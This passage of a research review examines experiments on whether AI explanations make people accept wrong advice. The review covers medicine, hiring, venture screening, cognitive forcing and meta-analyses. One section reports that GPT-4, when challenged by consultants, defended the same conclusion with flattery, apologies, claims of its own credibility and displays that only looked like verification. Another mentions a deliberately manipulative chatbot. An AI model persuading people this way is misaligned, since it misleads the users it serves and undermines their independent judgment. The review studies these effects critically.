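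On average, students who saw rationales moved their points as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when its advice was right and 79.2% accurate when its advice was wrong. Its true accuracy was about 73%, so they overrated it by 15.2 percentage points when it was right and 6.2 when it was wrong.

The 15.2-point figure in the paper's abstract overstates the effect of the rationales. They raised the implied accuracy by only 4.3 points, so students must have overrated the AI considerably even without them. The 15.2 points also come only from cases where the AI was right. A student who sees the right drug recommended may remember why it is right, and then has good reason to move more points than the AI's average accuracy would justify. The formula also counts anyone who puts all 100 points on the recommended drug as believing that the AI is infallible, so students who rounded "almost sure" up to 100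 would have raised the average.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a worse balance of harm and benefit in a smaller trial of 111 novice medical students, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over no explanation. If correct explanations had no benefit at all, explanations would lower overall accuracy however rarely the AI was wrong. But a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit.

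### Failing to help and making things worse

When someone accepts wrong advice that came with an explanation, the explanation may have made the advice more convincing, or it may only have failed to expose the mistake in advice that was already convincing. Khanna and colleagues found that explanations made wrong advice more convincing. Several experiments with professionals found only that explanations failed to expose the mistake, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that explanations do harm.

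*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) studied 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to Healthcare Dive, they read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some descriptions included an AI's prediction, and some of those predictions came with highlighting on the X-ray.

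The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example toward diagnosing pneumonia in patients over 80. According to Michigan Engineering, the highlighting on these X-rays showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density. As in the earlier lung cancer example, the explanation gave clinicians a good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

The table shows how accuracy changed compared with no AI.

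| | Prediction only | Prediction and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians did much worse when they saw biased predictions, and highlighting helped little. Those who also saw the highlighting did about 2 points better than those who saw only the biased prediction, with a 95% interval from roughly 3 points worse to 7 points better. The experiment is strong evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians, and fairly good evidence that this type of explanation doesn't protect them. It provides no evidence that explanations increase overreliance.

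In *Explainability Does Not Mitigate the Negative Impact of Incorrect AI Advice in a Personnel Selection Task*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) report five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees. Wrong advice about job candidates led to worse decisions. In three of the experiments, some participants also saw heat maps or charts explaining the advice, but these did not reduce the damage.

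In *Quantifying the Impact of AI Recommendations with Explanations on Prescription Decision Making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but showing which patient data had most affected those suggestions added no measurable influence. The explanation was a simple form of feature highlighting, so doctors might respond differently to a persuasive paragraph. The main outcome was how far the advice moved prescriptions, not how often doctors accepted a wrong dose.

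Some experiments can't show whether explanations make people accept more wrong advice. In *Non-task Expert Physicians Benefit from Correct Explainable AI Advice When Reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found that physicians made the most accurate diagnoses when the AI's advice came with markings on the image. But all of the advice was correct, so anything that made physicians accept more of it would have improved their scores. The Radiological Society of North America describes an experiment in which physicians received both right and wrong advice, but always with an explanation, either a box drawn on the X-ray or a set of similar past images. The results can be used to compare the two types of explanation with each other, but not with advice without an explanation.

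*Fool Me Once?* (2024) avoided both problems. 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some images came with one of three types of explanation and others with none. The accuracy of the explanations varied independently of whether the diagnosis was correct. Accurate explanations helped when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they misled people into agreeing with it, perhaps because correct observations about the image made the wrong conclusion more credible. Explanations full of mistakes made people do worse when the AI was right. The participants seem to have judged the diagnosis partly by the quality of the explanation, which is the risk that Fok and Weld described.

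### Does expertise protect people?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the public with physicians. In the first of its two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and a confidence score. Some also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written rationale from a language model.

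The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy compared with judging the images unaided.

| | Prediction and confidence only | Heat map | Similar images | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 points | +9.5 points | +10.9 points | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong | −14.6 points | −15.3 points | −17.0 points | −21.1 points |
| All images | +4.8 points | +5.5 points | +6.3 points | +7.7 points |

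Compared with the prediction alone, written rationales raised scores by about 5 points when the AI was right and lowered them by more than 6 when it was wrong. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.035). The rationales increased overreliance but still produced the best overall scores, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, the same effects would make the rationales harmful overall. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that people found the explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

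In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed their three most likely diagnoses. Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted these predictions.

That conclusion is hard to support, because the task was so difficult. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much even if they had adopted all of the AI's wrong suggestions. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another has still followed bad advice, but this doesn't change the accuracy score.

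To test the role of training more directly, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students. They counted people as "deferential" if they got no diagnosis right when the AI was wrong, and found more such people among the students than among the physicians (p = 0.037). This measure also mixes deference with lack of knowledge. Each person saw only two or three cases in which the AI was wrong, so someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a three in four chance of getting all of them wrong and being counted as deferential. The physicians may have been less willing to follow the AI, or they may just have known more dermatology.

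Physicians' resistance also seems to have depended on when they saw the AI's advice. The share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer and a written rationale before giving their own diagnosis than when they answered first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the effect of explanations as fading sharply with clinical training, "though not completely".

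Adding written rationales to the AI's prediction did not detectably improve physicians' accuracy. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with rationales and 25.8 points with the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Rationales did make physicians' confidence better match whether they were right, which could help them decide when to ask a specialist.

In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, knowing more did not protect students from wrong advice. Among the more capable students who were suitably unsure of their answers, rationales added 3.6 points when the AI was right and subtracted 12.4 points when it was wrong. For these students, rationales would help on balance only if the AI were right more than about 78% of the time, and GPT-4o was right less often than that. Students who did poorly but felt certain benefited the most, possibly because wrong advice could do little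 harm to people who were already wrong. The analysis was exploratory and the groups were small, so these findings are tentative.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most encouraging result with professionals comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. In this study, 101 American radiologists, averaging nearly 14 years' experience, diagnosed 20 difficult cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The other three saw either a standard answer from GPT-4, five possible diagnoses with a brief comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard answer.

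In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists accepted 30.4% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning. With the standard answer, they accepted between 25.0% and 30.6%, depending on whether the text around the diagnosis was itself correct. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the AI's errors. Radiologists did accept more of the right diagnoses with the reasoning (between 91% and 94%) than with the standard answer (between 81% and 90%).

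Part of the gain in accuracy came from better advice rather than from how people responded to the reasoning. GPT-4 was more accurate when asked to reason step by step, so this group received the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the group given the standard answer. That difference could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The radiologists with step-by-step reasoning still did better after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the researchers found no significant effect when they included only cases where all versions of the AI were equally right or wrong. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

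The standard answer averaged 63 words, and the published example includes a short argument for the diagnosis, so the experiment mostly compares a long explanation with a short one. It suggests that experienced radiologists can read a detailed rationale without becoming more likely to accept wrong diagnoses, which differs from what Khanna and colleagues found with students. It doesn't show that the rationale made the radiologists better at catching mistakes.

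Radiologists did much worse with the list of five diagnoses, giving the AI's top suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues think a long list creates an illusion of completeness, so people stop looking for diagnoses that aren't on it.

### Specialists who misread the evidence

Expertise should be most useful when the AI cites evidence, because a specialist can judge whether a source supports an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answers from an AI system, CORA, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. After judging whether each citation supported CORA's answer, the physicians could change their own.

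The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The next table covers only the questions on which either the physician or CORA was right, but not both.

| | No citation judged supportive | At least one citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
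| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 cases when they saw no such support.

Judging CORA's answers by their citations was a reasonable strategy. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians found a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The strategy failed on the minority of wrong answers that seemed well supported.

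The study shows that specialists can read a source, conclude that it supports a wrong answer, and drop a right one. It doesn't show that citations caused the physicians to give up right answers. Every physician saw citations, so we don't know how many right answers they would have abandoned after seeing CORA's answer alone. Physicians who had already begun to doubt their own answers might also have judged the citations more generously. The bottom row contains only 48 decisions.

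### Screening real proposals

Many professional decisions can't be checked against a known correct answer. MIT Solve, for example, which runs competitions for social ventures, has to decide which of its many applicants deserve a closer look. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with its directors on a field experiment, reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, that used 48 real entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. The 228 evaluators, 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 screeners from the wider community, made 3,002 decisions.

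Evaluators decided whether each entry should pass the first round. They had no AI in one condition, saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4 in another, and saw the recommendation with a written rationale in the third. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of the three conditions.

The paper's conclusions have changed considerably since its first version in 2024, which focused on how often people followed the AI. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, evaluators who saw a rationale followed it 12 percentage points more often. The rationale made no significant difference when the grounds were objective. Results were similar for non-experts and people with expertise in this kind of evaluation. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* described the rationales as "particularly effective", which makes sense only if following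 the AI counts as success.

By 2025, the paper had a new title and a less favorable conclusion. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane and Boussioux (2025) argue that rationales increase reliance on the AI instead of strengthening human judgment. They report that both groups with AI made better decisions than people without it, but rationales did not improve decisions beyond the recommendation alone.

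The latest version is even more critical. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports its conclusion that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Evaluators who saw rationales were especially likely to follow GPT-4 when it recommended rejection, including when it was wrong, so they turned down more entries that deserved to advance.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the benchmark for correct decisions was the judgment of four human experts. If an evaluator rejected an entry that the experts would have advanced, the researchers counted this as a mistake. Nobody knows which ventures would have succeeded, so the experiment shows that rationales drew evaluators away from the experts' view on some entries, which is a problem only to the extent that the experts were right. Expert judgment is a sensible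 standard for a screening round, and probably the best available, but it is weaker than the known answers in a maze or a drug question.

The agreement rates also suggest that most of the influence came from the recommendation rather than the rationale. Okoone reports that evaluators without AI made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time, compared with about 75% in both groups that saw its recommendations. The recommendation raised agreement by roughly 20 points, and the rationale can't have added much on average. Its effect was concentrated in the rejections. Evaluators who saw it advanced fewer entries that the experts would have rejected, but rejected more that the experts would have advanced.

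The claim that rationales cancelled out the benefit of AI advice needs some care, because people given advice alone can differ significantly from those without AI, and people given advice with rationales can fail to, even when the two advice groups barely differ from each other. The increase in wrongly rejected entries is more specific evidence of harm. MIT Solve's *generative ai for philanthropic workflows whitepaper* is more positive, reporting that AI assistance brought evaluators closer to the experts and helped novices most. It also warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential.

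### Consultants who argued with GPT-4

In all these experiments, the explanation was a fixed piece of text or a marked-up image. The 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants in the study that Walsh describes could ask GPT-4 for more reasons, and often did. They had to analyze a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts and sorted GPT-4's replies by the persuasive tactics they contained.

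When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of greater care, but reached the same conclusion. After further challenges, the replies used a wider mix of tactics, including claims about GPT-4's own credibility. Some replies looked like verification, with prominent calculations and precise figures.

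This is a detailed record of how GPT-4 behaved under questioning, but it doesn't test whether explanations increase overreliance. The researchers didn't compare these consultants with others who saw GPT-4's recommendation without arguments for it, so the consultants might have accepted the same wrong recommendations without any persuasion. The researchers also didn't randomly assign some people to push back harder, so the longest arguments may have been about the points most in doubt.

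## Experiments that change when and how the explanation appears

In most of the experiments described so far, people saw the AI's answer and explanation before they had thought about the case. Some researchers have instead delayed the advice or made people think before accepting it, an approach called cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments.

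### Holding back the AI's answer

Buçinca and colleagues designed their meal experiment mainly to test cognitive forcing. As well as immediate explained advice, they tried three designs:

- On request: participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- Own answer first: participants chose an ingredient and a substitute alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their choices.
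- Wait: participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

The researchers expected people who had already formed a guess to use the explanation to test it. Results for the three designs did not differ significantly, so the table pools them. The row for questions the AI got right is calculated from the other figures.

| | No AI | Immediate explained advice | Cognitive forcing |
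|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Right ingredient and best substitute, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best substitute, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

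Forcing reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient, but when the AI was wrong, people using it still did much worse than people without AI. Forcing also seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong ingredients grew from about 8 percentage points to about 19, because they rejected many more wrong suggestions but only a few more right ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing reduced reliance on right advice.

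Forcing raised accuracy in choosing the ingredient by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. It would therefore improve that choice overall only with an AI that is right less than about 79% of the time. This AI was right 75% of the time, so overall accuracy barely changed. Forcing helped less with the whole decision. When the AI was wrong, acceptance of its full suggestion, both ingredient and substitute, fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

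It isn't clear that forcing worked by making people study the explanation, which revealed little about the AI's mistakes. People may have caught more errors just because they had looked at the photograph themselves. A group that had to wait for the AI's answer and got no explanation with it would have helped settle this.

Vasconcelos and colleagues see forcing as changing what people give up by making an effort. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway loses no time by thinking during the wait.

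*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that these designs still explain only the machine's decision. If a person chooses to replace the potatoes and the AI then suggests replacing the carrots, the person gets reasons for the AI's choice but no help in judging their own.

### Who benefited, and what people liked

Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into a high and a low half. They conclude that forcing mainly helped the high half. On questions the AI got wrong, the share of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11% in the high half and from 3% to 6% in the low half. Only the high half's increase was statistically significant, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. For the ingredient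 alone, the two halves gained about equally (from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half).

When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least and found most difficult. People high in need for cognition, who supposedly gained the most, rated forcing lower than immediate advice on trust and preference. An organization that chose an interface by asking its users would therefore tend to choose one with which they miss more of the AI's errors.

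### Advice during or after a person's own judgment

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested timing in three preregistered experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. A real face-recognition model gave a verdict of "match" or "mismatch" without a reason and was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's advice immediately for half of the pairs and only on request for the other half. They requested it only 27% of the time, and their overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions. When advice was on request, the odds of a right decision were 13% lower if the AI was right and about 40% higher if it was wrong, though the second difference was not statistically significant by itself. It seems that people mostly just agreed with the AI less often, without clearly getting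 better at telling right advice from wrong advice.

When people did ask for advice, they followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Kokje and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment by Papenkordt (2024), in which people who requested explanations accepted correct advice more often but did not accept wrong advice less often.

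In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict, and a similarity score for the two faces appeared either automatically or on request. Across all the pairs, how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between the two conditions, whether the AI was right or wrong. Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that scores on request reduced overreliance, because people followed the AI less on the pairs for which they chose to see the score. But people may have asked for the score because they already doubted the verdict, so comparing all the pairs is fairer.

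In the third experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them. They could then change their answer. The table compares this procedure with immediate advice, using rates calculated from the published results.

| | Immediate advice | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI when it was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
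| Final answer agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

People ended up agreeing with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, and by the break-even rule this design would raise accuracy only with an AI that is right more than about 85% of the time. The paper describes delayed advice as a way to reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance, but in this experiment's final answers, overreliance rose and underreliance fell.

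The disagreement comes from how the researchers count overreliance. If it means giving up a right answer after seeing wrong advice, it happened on only 12% of the AI's errors. On another 26%, people had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared. Kokje and colleagues blame these shared mistakes for the worse result on the AI's errors, and report that the design does better once they are excluded. But people who got immediate advice would presumably have made about as many such mistakes on their own, and nobody could identify and exclude those because these people never answered alone.

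The design still can't warn people about an error that they and the AI both make, and they may take the lack of a warning as confirmation.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice may matter more when the advice comes with an argument, since it seems to have protected some of the physicians in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment from wrong advice.

### Making people reflect

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, studied 108 people choosing meals for managing diabetes. Participants answered each of 20 questions three times: alone, after seeing the AI's choice, and with one of six kinds of support. These included written and visual explanations, confidence levels, and questions meant to make people reflect on the AI's choice.

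The AI was right 77.5% of the time. After seeing its choice, people corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers on questions the AI got right, and gave up 94 of their 203 right answers on questions the AI got wrong. Their accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%.

Confidence levels gave the clearest benefit in the last step, helping people follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. The results for the reflective questions are hard to interpret because the paper reports in one place that they improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong and in another that they reduced it. It also gives conflicting accounts of which explanations raised accuracy. Each kind of support had only 18 users. Everyone had already answered alone, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helps.

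In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways of prompting people to reflect on longer AI work. The 214 participants judged whether an AI's plans for writing tasks, and the drafts based on them, were ready to use. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind a step of the plan. A second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

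People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and also rejected the fewest sound ones, which would mean they were better at telling the two apart. But their overreliance was significantly lower only when compared with people given the "what if" questions, who had the highest rate. The difference between looking for assumptions and having no questions could be due to chance, so the abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" goes further than this evidence supports.

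In a further analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group gave *less* accurate feedback than the group without questions. The analysis also reverses the tasks' order of difficulty, making the faulty drafts look easier to judge than the sound ones. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong, in which case the analysis would favor the assumptions questions.

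Requiring more effort from users doesn't always help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery and favoring a brand. People followed its steered recommendations 71.7% of the time without warnings and 53.7% of the time when a warning appeared during the manipulation. Requiring them to write a reply to the warning as well produced no detectable reduction. The researchers suggest that writing took attention away from the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention. With 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also measured only responses to manipulation, so it doesn't show whether the warnings would also make people reject good advice. *AI Watchdog* cites another recent experiment, by Vejandla and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing failed to counter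 biased AI advice about mental health emergencies.

Another approach is to leave part of the explanation for the person to work out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the maze results, because if an explanation makes an answer easy to check, hiding part of it makes checking harder.

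The wording of the advice can matter too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. A biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when it recommended what to do, but not when it only flagged a feature of the case. Participants were unbiased without AI, so they could have avoided the bias by ignoring the flags, and the result doesn't show that flags help people tell good advice from bad.

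### Explanations only when the AI is confident

If explanations make people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, one response is to show explanations only when the AI is probably right. Bansal and colleagues used a mild version of this with adaptive explanations, which gave reasons for one answer when the AI's confidence was high and for two when it was lower. A stricter version would show no explanation when confidence fell below a threshold.

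This requires well-calibrated confidence scores. For example, answers the AI gives with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. The threshold then follows from the break-even rule. In the earlier worked example, explanations raised acceptance of right advice by 5 points and of wrong advice by 15, so they help only on answers more than 75% likely to be right.

Suppose this AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. It is confident about 80 answers, of which 72 are right, and unsure about 20, of which 8 are right.

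| Explanations shown | Team accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 8 |
| Always | 81% | 11 |
| Only when the AI is confident | 82.4% | 9.2 |

The threshold gives the best accuracy, but people still accept more wrong answers than they would without explanations. All of the increase comes from the eight confident errors, where the high confidence and the explanation both encourage people to accept the wrong answer. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because it describes average accuracy and doesn't show which confident answers are wrong.

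If the AI is overconfident, the method can also lower accuracy. If only 70% of the confident answers were right, explaining them would lower accuracy on those answers by about one point.

How often this would happen depends on the system. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, only one of the AI's eight errors in each set was among the 25 reviews it was most confident about, so a confidence threshold would have withheld explanations for most errors. On LSAT questions, by contrast, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

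A threshold also makes sense only for explanations that mainly persuade. Some explanations, such as a highlighted path through a maze, let people check the answer. These are most useful when the AI is likely to be wrong, but the threshold would hide them in those cases.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision, based on the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also treats need for cognition as a reason to vary support between people. Adapting the forcing would save effort, but a system that forces people to think only when the AI is unsure would not prompt them to question its confident errors.

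### The price in time, effort and good advice

A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to 100 decisions. Asking people for their own answer first takes as long as doing the task, so it loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save. Showing advice only after a disagreement leaves less to read (advice appeared for about 15% of the face pairs), but people still have to answer every case. Advice on request adds little time, but people may not ask for it when they need it. In the face-matching experiment, people who had to request advice made more mistakes on pairs the AI got right. Questions about a plan's assumptions didn't detectably increase the mental effort people reported, though answering them still takes time.

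Forcing people to think about each recommendation leads them to reject more good advice as the AI improves. If the rates from the meal experiment stayed the same, forcing would correct about five ingredient choices in every 100 and turn about four right choices into wrong ones with an AI that is right 75% of the time. With an AI right 95% of the time, it would correct about one and make about five wrong. The loss on right advice is a rough estimate, and people might behave differently with a better AI. Even so, forcing people to think about every recommendation from a very accurate AI is worthwhile only if a missed error does much more harm than a rejected right answer.

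## What the pooled studies show and how far they can be trusted

A single experiment's result may be due to chance or to something peculiar to its task, AI or participants. A meta-analysis combines many experiments, which reduces the influence of chance and makes small effects easier to detect. Researchers first put the results on a common scale by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

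### What explanations add to accuracy

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found only nine articles with suitable data, containing 11 comparisons between people who saw AI advice with an explanation and people who saw the advice alone. The average effect of adding an explanation was close to zero, but effects varied a good deal between experiments. They estimated that the effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74.

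They also counted a confidence score as an explanation. Every group that had AI help in Bansal and colleagues' large experiment saw one, so that experiment contributed nothing to the comparison.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations made no significant difference. This evidence is indirect, because the results with and without explanations often came from different experiments, with different tasks and AI systems.

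*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles and compared groups within each study. The comparison of explained advice with advice alone included about 7,700 people.

| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Results pooled | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice vs. no AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 33 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
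| Explained advice vs. no AI | Haag | 38 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained advice vs. advice alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 11 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Explained advice vs. advice alone | Haag | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Person with explained AI vs. the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Person with unexplained AI vs. the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

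An effect of 0.09 is tiny. If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person who saw advice with explanations would outscore one who saw only the advice about 52.5% of the time, and one who had no AI about 64% of the time. So nearly all of the benefit comes from the advice itself.

Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws such as poor randomization or selective reporting distorted its results. The effect of explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies (−0.04 to 0.14), 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.28 in high-risk studies (0.11 to 0.45). Only four studies were high-risk, but excluding them lowered the overall effect to 0.07, which was no longer clearly different from zero (−0.01 to 0.15). The ratings were also fairly lenient. A study could count as low-risk without a published analysis plan, because such plans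 are uncommon in the field.

The type of explanation made no significant difference either (p = 0.49). The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which information influenced the AI, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for descriptions of what would have changed the AI's answer. But each of these broad categories can mix explanations that let people check an answer with ones that don't. Haag didn't look for studies of written rationales or reasoning traces, so these results are weak evidence about explanations from language models.

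Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, they again found that people did better with AI than without it (0.53, from 0.45 to 0.61). In the few experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18).

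In this newer set, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Language models may explain their answers more usefully than older systems did. But the gain is measured against people working without AI, and the comparison is between different experiments, so the systems that gave explanations may just have been more accurate. The researchers also tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these findings as exploratory.

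### Why flat accuracy can hide overreliance

None of these meta-analyses pooled how often people accepted wrong advice. They pooled overall performance, which can stay flat or improve while overreliance rises.

In the invented example near the start, team accuracy rose by one point while acceptance of wrong advice rose by 15 points. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, the one-point gain would be an effect size of 0.09, the same as Haag's. An explanation that made people slightly better at spotting errors could produce the same effect size.

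Pooling is also a problem because the experiments used AI systems of different accuracy. By the break-even rule, the same change in people's behavior can raise their accuracy with one AI and lower it with another. The average effect on accuracy could therefore be near zero even if people became more accepting of wrong advice in every experiment. Haag couldn't test whether the AI's accuracy explained the differences between studies, because too few studies reported that accuracy or it varied too little.

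A meta-analysis that pooled acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately could settle much of this. For now, the best evidence on wrong advice comes from individual experiments that randomly assigned explanations and reported both rates. The closest thing to a summary is Raees and Papangelis's review of experiments on appropriate reliance, which classified attempts to improve it as having a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no effect in six. Counting studies this way gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one, and some of the attempts involved something other than explanations.

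### Whether outcome feedback makes explanations useful

Most participants in these experiments never learned whether their decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiments therefore underestimate how well people can perform with AI. People who get feedback on their decisions can learn which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong and what its explanations tend to look like in those cases.

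Researchers re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that the typical experiment had one session, about 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the 74 gave outcome feedback in any condition.

The table shows how people with AI compared with the better of the two alone.

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
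| All results | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Results with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

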